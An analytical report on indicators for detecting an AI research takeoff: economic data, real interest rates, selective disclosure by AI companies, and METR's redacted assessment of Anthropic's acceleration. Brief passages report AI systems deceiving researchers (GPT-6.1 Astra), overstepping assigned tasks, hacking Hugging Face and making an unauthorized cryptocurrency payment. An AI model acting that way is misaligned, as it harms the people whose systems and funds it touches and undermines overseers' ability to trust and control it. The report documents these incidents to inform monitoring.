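The Lab deliberately requires a falling indicator to recover lost ground before it counts, and it treats the persistence of a rising trend as evidence in itself. That is reasonable for judging whether the economy is moving toward one in which capital does most of the work. It is much less helpful for detecting a takeoff, because both strong ratings went to indicators that the Lab describes as continuing their historical upward trends. The Lab could fix this by publishing a second set of ratings that compares each indicator with the level its past trend would predict. An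 indicator that scored high on both would show that something had changed.

### Twelve chances for a false alarm

Even if nothing had changed in the economy, each indicator would have a 5% chance of a strong rating. For 12 independent indicators, the chance of at least one false "strong" is:

1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46

An ordinary economy would therefore produce a strong rating almost half the time. By the same reasoning, an average of 2.4 of the 12 indicators would be at or above the 80th percentile by chance. In July, six were, and six or more would be there by chance only about 2% of the time.

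That 2% makes the July results look more impressive than they are, because the indicators are not independent. For example, higher output growth tends to raise both measures of productivity growth. When indicators move together, so do their false alarms. If all 12 always moved together, there would be a 5% chance that all 12 were falsely "strong" at once, and otherwise none would be.

Using 2010 also raises the true error rate above 5% for any indicator with a long-standing upward trend. In July, the tracker's only strong ratings were for two indicators that were continuing such trends. Formal methods of combining indicators can correct for some of these problems, but they cannot turn a continuing trend into evidence of acceleration.

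### Growth, productivity and labor's share in late 2026

The latest official estimate, revised on November 25, is that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. But productivity, measured as output per hour worked in nonfarm businesses, was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put that growth at the low end of the range for the past two years. If an AI takeoff had reached the wider economy, productivity growth should be well above its recent range.

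Some of the output growth comes from building data centers, which adds to GDP even if the chips inside never do anything useful. The addition is smaller than the amount spent because the United States imports much of the equipment. Federal Reserve economists estimated that AI-related spending contributed about 0.75 percentage points to GDP growth before subtracting imports and 0.14 points after, Axios reported. The net contribution also varied a lot from quarter to quarter, so a strong quarter can reflect the timing of chip deliveries.

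Workers' share of income is falling. The International Business Times reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 could be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This fits the tracker's strong rating for the capital share. But the decline began long before modern AI, and only a faster decline, together with faster productivity growth, would suggest that machines had started to replace labor on a large scale.

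Carollo and colleagues similarly concluded that US productivity growth had picked up in recent years mostly for reasons that predated the spread of generative AI. They judged AI's own effect to be small so far.

Narrower data can show changes sooner. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks monthly employment at 25,000 firms that use the payroll company ADP. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has shrunk by 3.8% a year since ChatGPT's release, while employment in the least exposed has grown by 2.0% a year. Across all ages, employment has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed. One team of economists found that exposure to remote work could explain the drop in junior hiring, but the Lab's researchers found the same pattern after controlling for remote work and interest rates. These figures concern the effects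 of AI that employers already use, so they are little help in judging the speed of AI research.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey run from October 2025 to February 2026, economists expected AI to be far more capable by 2030 but GDP and productivity to stay close to their historical trends. If they are right, GDP growth near its historical trend is not evidence against rapid AI progress. Kokotajlo goes further in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* and argues that AI could take over before GDP accelerates at all, in which case GDP would never give a useful warning.

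### Could interest rates give an earlier signal?

Bond prices depend on what investors expect, so they could respond years before output does. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that expectations of a takeoff should raise real interest rates, which are rates after subtracting inflation. People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect AI to kill everyone. In both cases, borrowers must offer higher rates to attract savings. The simplest form of the standard equation is:

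r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is expected growth in consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, δ is zero and γ is 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 5% raises the real interest rate from 3% to 6%.

Even a modest probability of a takeoff could visibly raise real bond yields. A bond that pays $100 in ten years costs about $82 at a real yield of 2%. If investors came to believe there was a 10% chance that by then they would be dead, or so rich that $100 meant nothing to them, they would pay 10% less for the bond, about $74, and its yield would rise to about 3.1%.

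Chow and colleagues support the theory with data from inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, where higher real interest rates tended to come before higher growth over the next 10 to 20 years. These periods overlap, so the charts contain fewer independent observations than they appear to. They consider share prices a worse signal, because faster growth would raise profits but higher rates would reduce the present value of those profits.

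When Chow and colleagues first made the argument in a forum post, long-term real rates were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or the markets were badly wrong. Rates have risen a lot since then. The US 10-year real yield was 2.91% on December 2, 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). Chinn pointed out in September (*Is It Real?*, 2026) that most of the increase in 10-year Treasury yields so far that year was in real rates, not expected inflation.

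Heavy borrowing is a simpler explanation for high interest rates than expectations of a takeoff. In August, Robertson (2026) reported in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that real yields in major economies had reached their highest in more than a decade as governments and AI companies sold more bonds. Kiplinger's *The AI Boom Is Fueling The Economy* also attributes higher rates to technology companies' debts. Lenders who don't expect a takeoff can still demand higher rates from companies that build data centers.

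One way to separate these causes is to check how yields move when AI news arrives. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) examines the natural real rate, the level that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, which has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. The paper adds up the rate's movements in the three days around each of 26 major AI model releases between November 2022 and September 2025. If AI news had caused the rise, the total should be positive, but it was between −0.23 and −0.35 percentage points. News about government budgets accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and most of the rise remains unexplained. The data end before the 2026 increase.

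Andrews and Farboodi also found that long-term yields fell around 30 AI release dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In the standard model with γ equal to 2, the average fall would mean that investors lowered either their forecast of consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual chance they assigned to an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, and either would be an odd response to good news about AI progress.

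The result also depends on which releases an analyst includes. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren found that yields rose by roughly 0.1 points around the median open-model release. The cumulative effect of AI releases was hard to distinguish from zero when open models were included.

The theory that AI will raise real interest rates may have the direction wrong. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a 2026 model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which the safe interest rate falls to near zero while economic growth rises from 2% to 11%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that rates could fall if AI shifts wealth toward people who own risky assets such as shares, because people who buy safe bonds may then expect to become poorer and save more. But Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*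 (2025), found that competition to own a share of future AI wealth could push rates up well before any breakthrough. Whether high real rates are a useful warning therefore depends heavily on who would gain from AI and who holds the bonds.

Real yields are also noisy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) shows the 10-year real yield rising from 2.63% to 2.92% in ten days in November. That rise is about as large as the total effect Christensen and Rudebusch found for three years of AI releases.

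The difference between long-term and short-term yields may be more informative than the level of any one yield. If investors expected explosive growth to begin in, say, five years, ten-year bonds should yield much more than two-year bonds, because only the ten-year bonds would cover the period of high growth. In early December 2026 the gap was 0.21 percentage points, which gives little sign that bond markets expect a takeoff later in the decade. The gap might not reveal a takeoff expected within two years, because that would push up both yields, and both yields also include expected inflation.

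## How does selective disclosure by companies distort the picture?

Economic statistics arrive too late to warn of an AI takeoff, and most earlier indicators depend on what AI companies choose to publish. Selective disclosure means choosing which results to publish based on what they show. It can make the public record misleading even if every published figure is accurate.

### Where selection enters

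A company decides which measures to publish. OpenAI published its pretraining losses only after they had begun falling much faster. The timing may have been a coincidence, but OpenAI would have had less reason to publish a flat line. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

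The company also chooses which model to test. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote on answers from two unnamed models. Meta had customized that version to appeal to human voters. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, said Meta should have made the customization clearer (Willison, 2025).

Scores also depend on how much computing power and which tools a company gives the model during the test. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. The released version solved about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better tools or a different set of problems.

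Companies can disclose events long after they happen. In October 2026, OpenAI added four incidents from June to its public list of AI agent misbehavior.

A series of measurements can also stop or change. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models to voters, but officially listed only 47 as retired. In October 2026 the organization, now called Arena, changed how it scores AI agents' use of text commands and renamed the score, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The new method should be more accurate, but its scores can't simply continue the old series.

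Finally, companies remove passages from reports. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic also redacted one incident in full from its own August risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a Claude model that reviewed the risk report rated that incident among the most informative about alignment and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version.

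### Reasons to look fast and reasons to look slow

High figures attract investors, customers and recruits, but low figures are safer to show regulators and give rivals less reason to hurry. A company may also prefer low figures because crossing a threshold in its own safety policy brings new duties.

Anthropic's publications in 2026 show both kinds of figure. Its securities filing reported the 45-fold growth in code per engineer, while its August risk report put the research speedup below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version of that report expressed less certainty. Both figures can be true because they measure different things, but each suits its audience. These pressures don't always prevail, however. In November Anthropic determined that it had met its own threshold.

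The table gives the likely direction of bias for the main indicators. These are judgments based on the companies' incentives, since outsiders can't compare the published figures with the withheld ones.

| Indicator | Likely bias | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Company's benchmark scores for a released model | Too high for that model | The company picks the best variant, settings and tests |
| Public capability index and time horizon | Too low for the company's best model | Outsiders often cannot test unreleased models |
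| Pretraining loss | Too much acceleration | A company has more reason to publish after a sharp fall |
| AI's share of research, and code per engineer | Too high | The figures are easy to count and impress investors |
| Reported uplift | High in marketing, low in safety assessments | The audiences reward different answers |
| Company's own acceleration factor | Too low near a threshold | Crossing it brings new duties |
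| Computing power for internal research | Missing more often than wrong | It reveals strategy to rivals |
| Misbehavior by AI agents | Too low, especially for recent months | Companies find and publish incidents late |
| Capital spending and revenue | Small for past results, too high for plans | Auditors check accounts but not ambitions |

If companies are consistently selective about what they disclose, the resulting bias does little harm to estimates of pace, as with a constant bias in Claude's ratings of its own work. Changes in how selective they are distort those estimates.

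### How private testing can imitate progress

Suppose a company tests several equally good variants of a model and publishes only the highest score. Each score contains some random error, and the highest one probably got there with the help of a lucky error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected best of n scores, in standard deviations above the mean, is:

expected best = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

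Here φ(x) is the normal density at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a single score falls below x. The formula covers the case where one score equals x and the other n − 1 are lower.

| Variants tested | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 25 | 1.97 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

Suppose the standard deviation is 2 points on a capability index. A company that tests 3 variants of one model and 25 of the next will overstate the first score by 1.7 points and the second by 3.9, so the extra private testing adds 2.2 points of apparent progress.

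This matters more when the models are closer together in time. If true progress is 15 points a year and the models are a year apart, the published gain is 17.2 points, for an acceleration factor of 1.15. If they are only two months apart, true progress is 2.5 points and the published gain is 4.7, for a factor of 1.9. Selection alone could then bring the factor close to a threshold of 2 with no change in the real pace.

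Choosing among variants can also bring real gains, because some variants may be better than others. Suppose their true abilities have a standard deviation of 3 points and the test adds random error with a standard deviation of 4. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the best of 25 should score 9.8 points above the mean. True ability accounts for 9/25 of the variance in scores, so 3.5 points of that lead should be real. The other 6.3 points should disappear when someone tests the model again.

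### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Singh and colleagues documented this kind of selection with data on 2 million votes. They found 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, just before the release of Llama 4, along with 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Companies could see the scores without having to publish them. Several members of the team worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard.

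The team also ran an experiment in which it submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. They scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' scores were within the normal margin of error. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because random error is what makes the best of several scores too high.

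LMArena's criticism of the paper's simulation is stronger. The gain from testing 10 variants is about 100 points in the paper's summary, but the gain from testing 20 is about 50 points in its main text. LMArena said the result depended on an arbitrary choice of variance. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

Dividing each gain by the expected best gives an implied standard deviation of about 65 or 27 points for the simulation's figures and about 5 for LMArena's. The identical copies had margins of roughly 20 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the standard deviation was about 10, and the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high. Luck alone therefore probably gave an advantage much smaller than 100 points, though enough to pass several close competitors.

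Private testing also gives companies data. The Cohere team collected 5.9% of the leaderboard's prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three. In the team's experiments, raising leaderboard data from zero to 70% of the training mix increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. If it does, a company could rise on the leaderboard without its models improving similarly elsewhere, and new votes would not remove the advantage.

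In May 2025, LMArena (2025) began marking a score as "provisional" if a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, until the released model received 2,000 new votes. The new votes reduce the error from lucky early votes but don't eliminate it. A score that is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes will still be about 6.6 points too high if the operators pool those votes with 2,000 new ones.

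By April 2026, the label applied to any model that had been tested anonymously before release, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). A company that wants a score before the official release must also confirm in writing that it will release the same model. But companies may still test several variants and receive the results privately, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how much selection went into a published score.

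### What silence should tell an outsider

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that companies cannot gain by hiding bad results. Suppose every company has a score between 0 and 100, wants to look as good as possible, and can either prove its score or stay silent. If outsiders assumed that silent companies averaged 50, every company above 50 would disclose. The silent ones would then average 25, so every company above 25 would disclose too. This "unraveling" continues until every company with a score above zero has disclosed.

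Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unraveling stops if outsiders don't know whether the information exists. Suppose only half of the companies have measured their score. A silent company may then have a bad result or no result. In equilibrium, companies that know their score disclose it if it is above 41 and otherwise stay silent. The silent group contains companies with unknown scores, which average 50, and companies hiding low scores, which average about 21. Their combined average is 41, so a company with a score of 30 looks better if it stays silent.

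Unraveling also stops if disclosure harms the company that discloses. Suppose every company knows its score, but publishing it would help rivals and hurt the company as much as losing 10 points. A company with a score of 20 would net 10 by disclosing. It would also get 10 by staying silent, because outsiders would judge it by the average of the silent companies, whose scores run from 0 to 20. Any company below 20 would stay silent.

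Both conditions apply to AI. Outsiders rarely know which internal measurements exist, and disclosure can harm the company. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Chan and colleagues accept that commercial sensitivity and staff privacy may justify sharing some metrics only with auditors or government officials.

Unraveling also depends on everyone agreeing about what counts as bad news. A company that wants to impress investors would hide slow progress, while one that fears regulation would hide fast progress. An outsider who doesn't know which motive is stronger can't tell whether a silent company is hiding slow progress or fast progress.

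Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. Suppose a company normally publishes a capability trend every quarter, and this quarter it doesn't. Before the missed report, an observer thought there was a 20% chance that the company's pace had doubled. The new odds are:

odds after silence = odds before × (chance of silence if the pace doubled / chance of silence if it did not)

The table shows the result for three invented companies.

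| Company | Chance of silence if pace doubled | Chance of silence if it did not | Probability of doubling after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears regulation | 60% | 30% | 33% |
| Often skips reports | 90% | 80% | 22% |
| Wants to impress investors | 20% | 40% | 11% |

In the first row, the odds rise from 1:4 to 1:2, a probability of one third. A missing report should therefore raise concern about one company, lower it about another and barely change it for a third. A record of when each company has published or skipped reports would help an observer estimate these chances.

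When an assessment is voluntary, readers may learn almost nothing from a company's absence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a pilot that companies could leave at any point without public notice, so a company missing from the report might have quit after a worrying result or never taken part. Companies could also redact non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned the redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

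Companies can also misinterpret gaps in their own data. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one in a report that rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR agreed with that conclusion based on other evidence, but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

### Models the public cannot see

Because AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, public trends lag behind internal progress. If the delay stays constant at, say, four months, a change in the pace of progress appears in public four months late.

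A growing release delay can completely hide an acceleration. Suppose a company's best internal model has been improving by 15 points a year, and on January 1 the pace doubles to 30. On that date, its best released model is four months behind, or 5 points lower. Over the year the delay grows to eight months, so at the end of December the best released model matches the internal model from the end of April, which was 10 points above the internal level on January 1. The public has seen a gain of 15 points, which matches the old pace, while the internal gain was 30.

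A shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it is. If internal progress stays at 15 points a year and the delay falls from eight months to four over a year, the public sees 16 months of progress in 12, an acceleration factor of 1.33.

Toner and colleagues warn that the gap may widen if research speeds up, so public data could become least reliable when people most need it. Unreleased models already accounted for most of the difference between METR's trend for Anthropic and the flatter trend Anthropic had published.

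The gap between companies' internal models and publicly documented ones is not always large. In METR's spring pilot, four companies shared their most capable internal models. According to a summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, those models were not significantly ahead of the best publicly documented ones as of May 19. But the internal models were from February and March, and the companies may have built better ones by May.

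Companies never release some models. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, only a month after GPT-6 Astra. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help.

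If the latest model is missing from a series, the most recent part of the trend looks flatter, and early warning depends on that part. A gap in the middle does little lasting harm because the next model will reveal most of the same progress.

The omission may also be systematic. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. If models that can do more on their own also fail safety tests more often, the strongest models will tend to be the first missing from the public record. OpenAI may have been right to withhold this model, but it could publish a model's capability scores without releasing the model.

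### Incidents disclosed months later

OpenAI began publishing its list of incidents after AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The first six reports under its new disclosure framework came out in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October the list had 19 incidents. Most had occurred in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

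Some of this delay came from detection and some from publication. On June 26, for example, a model made an unauthorized payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet during a test. OpenAI discovered the payment in September and published it in October. A rule requiring immediate publication would have removed only the delay between September and October.

Late reports make recent months look better than they were. Suppose 10 incidents occur every month, and a company has published 1 of them by the end of that month, 4 by the end of the next, 7 a month later and all 10 a month after that. A chart made at the end of October would show 10 incidents for July, 7 for August, 4 for September and 1 for October, even though the actual number stayed the same.

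| Month | Incidents that occurred | Incidents published by the end of October |
|---|---|---|
| June | 10 | 10 |
| July | 10 | 10 |
| August | 10 | 7 |
| September | 10 | 4 |
| October | 10 | 1 |

An analyst who knows the usual delays can correct for them by dividing each month's count by the share of incidents normally published by the time of the count. For September, that gives 4/0.4 = 10 incidents. The correction requires the date of each incident as well as its publication date, and it fails if the delays change.

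The count also depends on how hard the company looks. After these incidents, OpenAI extended its misalignment monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic. It may therefore report more incidents in 2027 even if its models behave no worse.

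## What did outside assessors find inside a frontier laboratory?

In a high-access assessment, outside evaluators study a company's internal data, interview its staff and learn about models the public has never seen. This can fill some of the gaps that selective disclosure leaves. On November 5, 2026, METR published such an assessment of the pace of progress at Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it could not publish most of its evidence.

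### Eleven weeks of access

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used in training, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also shared forecasts for a future model and its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze the data.

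METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa reports that the access still exceeded METR's expectations. METR neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself, so its scores for those models came from Anthropic's records.

Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on that question. The change didn't affect the estimate of pace, but it left the public with no outside check on a figure that companies rarely disclose.

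METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

### What moves the estimate

METR's central judgment is that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. Most of the team agreed with this judgment, and METR said that a factor nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says Anthropic is developing AI about twice as quickly as a year ago, without mentioning the kind of task.

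The main public evidence is the trend in Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR tried several analyses, and the result varied a lot.

| Analysis | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | about 1.7 |

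The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption produced the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. If the old pace was 15 points a year, the new one could be anywhere from about 17 to 44 points.

Saturation makes this problem worse, because the result depends more on the statistical assumptions when fewer hard tasks remain. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so a repeat of this analysis in 2027 could be less certain even with more models.

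The drop to 1.4 when all developers are included is harder to interpret. METR offered two possible explanations, one of which is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low. dprkay reads the recent trend in METR's chart as about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15. If Anthropic had actually been gaining 21 points a year before October 2025, the factor would be 29/21, or about 1.4, and much of the acceleration would disappear.

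The other reading is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Other companies' scores would then overstate their models' abilities, and including those models would distort the comparison, making 1.9 the better estimate for Anthropic. The public part of the assessment doesn't show which reading is right, so 1.4 deserves more weight than its place as a secondary analysis suggests.

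Mowshowitz notes that adding the newest unreleased models instead raised the estimate from the 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to 1.9. METR could plot a model that Anthropic never released by using the day when most employees gained access to it.

The choice of date can matter as much as the score. If an analyst dated released models by their public launch and unreleased ones by their internal debut, a stage two months before launch, the unreleased models at the end of the chart would appear two months too early. At 29 points a year, that shift equals almost 5 points and would make the trend look steeper than it was.

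The extra models also add less information than the same number of unrelated models would. Two of the unreleased models on METR's chart have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay infers from this that the two models in each pair are versions of the same pretrained model. Their scores differ by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. If dprkay is right, an error that affects one model in a pair probably affects the other too.

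METR listed reasons why its overall judgment might be wrong in either direction. The true acceleration could be higher if AI is closer to automating research than it appears, or lower if Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was unusually slow, because a return to a normal pace would then look like an acceleration.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question.

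The percentage applies to the increase in pace, not to all progress. If the pace has doubled, the increase is as large as the old pace, and AI caused 0.8 of it. Without AI, progress would be 1.2 times as fast as in the baseline period. AI therefore makes progress 2/1.2 = 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In general:

speedup due to AI = F / (1 + (1 − q)(F − 1))

F is the acceleration factor, and q is the share of the increase that AI caused. The table applies the formula to METR's central estimate and to the lower and higher values that would not have surprised METR.

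| Acceleration factor | Speedup due to AI if it caused 50% of the increase | Speedup due to AI if it caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.13 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.14 |

AI alone would have doubled the pace only at values near the top of METR's range. The true speedup is probably slightly higher than these figures, because the formula ignores any help AI gave during the baseline period.

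METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic used more compute each year during the baseline period too, so compute could explain the faster pace only if it had begun to grow faster. This finding removes the most obvious rival explanation, but a company can also speed up its research by hiring people or finding a better training method.

Both may have contributed. METR judged that factors other than AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. The 80% figure is for October 2026, a year later. In METR's account, then, the pace first increased for mixed reasons, and AI has since become the main reason it remains high.

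The interviews give some idea of how AI could have this effect. One researcher recalled that an idea used to need a day or two of work before anyone could test it, so some experiments never happened. With AI, people now test many more ideas. In informal Slack emoji polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

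People still direct the work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training fully on its own, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon. The assessment is therefore evidence that AI greatly helps researchers, but much weaker evidence about what AI could do without them.

The 80% estimate is also the hardest part of the assessment to check. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this project or see the unredacted version, notes that the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI were redacted. Outsiders can redraw the chart of index scores, but they have almost no information for recalculating AI's share.

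### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's agreement. METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted information. It could also freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Under these terms, METR told readers that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

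METR also published a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss. The withheld evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. The public version has no acceleration figures for individual stages of training, such as pretraining and reinforcement learning.

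This arrangement is better than silent redaction because readers know roughly where the gaps are. But METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. It also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism.

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it has a stronger case than the one it made public. That may be true of the conclusion as a whole, because METR's judgment of about 2 drew on more than the index. But the non-public evidence is not decisive. METR wrote that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way, and that researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain about it.

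Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other AI developers go faster. METR reported this reason without endorsing it. It is plausible, since a list of the methods that had doubled a company's pace would be valuable to any rival, but outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material was that sensitive. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, who said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

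Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on November 27. In a letter of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) replied that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report. White called the effect on verification a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

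In a letter with the same title and date, Byrne (2026) asked for the report in confidence by December 11. He accepted the case for not publishing sensitive material, but argued that it did not rule out confidential disclosure to a committee. This is a good argument, because Anthropic had already shown the evidence to METR in confidence. The remaining question is which other outsiders it can trust, and the fear of helping rivals is not enough by itself to exclude a legislature.

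METR's spring pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had fewer problems of this kind. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. The pilot examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start operating without permission. Evidence about that risk may be easier to publish than evidence about pace, because it reveals less about how to train a better model.

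### Two risk reports

METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic told the public with what the company had written privately. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, the company wrote in the private version that its central estimate was just below 2 and more likely too high than too low, then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

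METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two." The public wording accurately summarized the central estimate, and the belief that this estimate was probably too high supports that wording. But nobody can measure the pace of AI research well enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Because 2 is the threshold in Anthropic's own policy, a reader of the public version would have thought the company was further from that threshold than its staff believed.

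The two organizations may also have been measuring different things. As Benzinga reported it, Anthropic's statement compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI. METR's November judgment compared progress with an earlier period. By the arithmetic above, if the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI sped up research by a factor of 1.67, so both statements could be true. Publishing a figure for each comparison would have prevented the confusion.

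In its review of the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. A company can be right about the level of risk and still understate the pace of progress.

METR had been harsher about the February report, in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR replied in May that the employee survey behind this argument was poor evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. METR's own earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

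More important for monitoring a takeoff, METR objected that the argument overlooked how AI could substantially accelerate research before automating it completely. This objection looks stronger now than it did in May. METR later dated the start of the faster trend in Anthropic's index to October 2025, four months before the February report. A company that asked only whether a model could replace its researchers would have correctly answered no while its research was already speeding up.

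METR would probably have disagreed with the February report's conclusion based only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated an important field. METR recommended larger surveys with finer answer options and asked Anthropic to report measures that would change earlier. The updated review makes clear that METR did not examine whether Anthropic had been right to leave the non-public evidence out of the report.

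### How alarming is a doubled pace?

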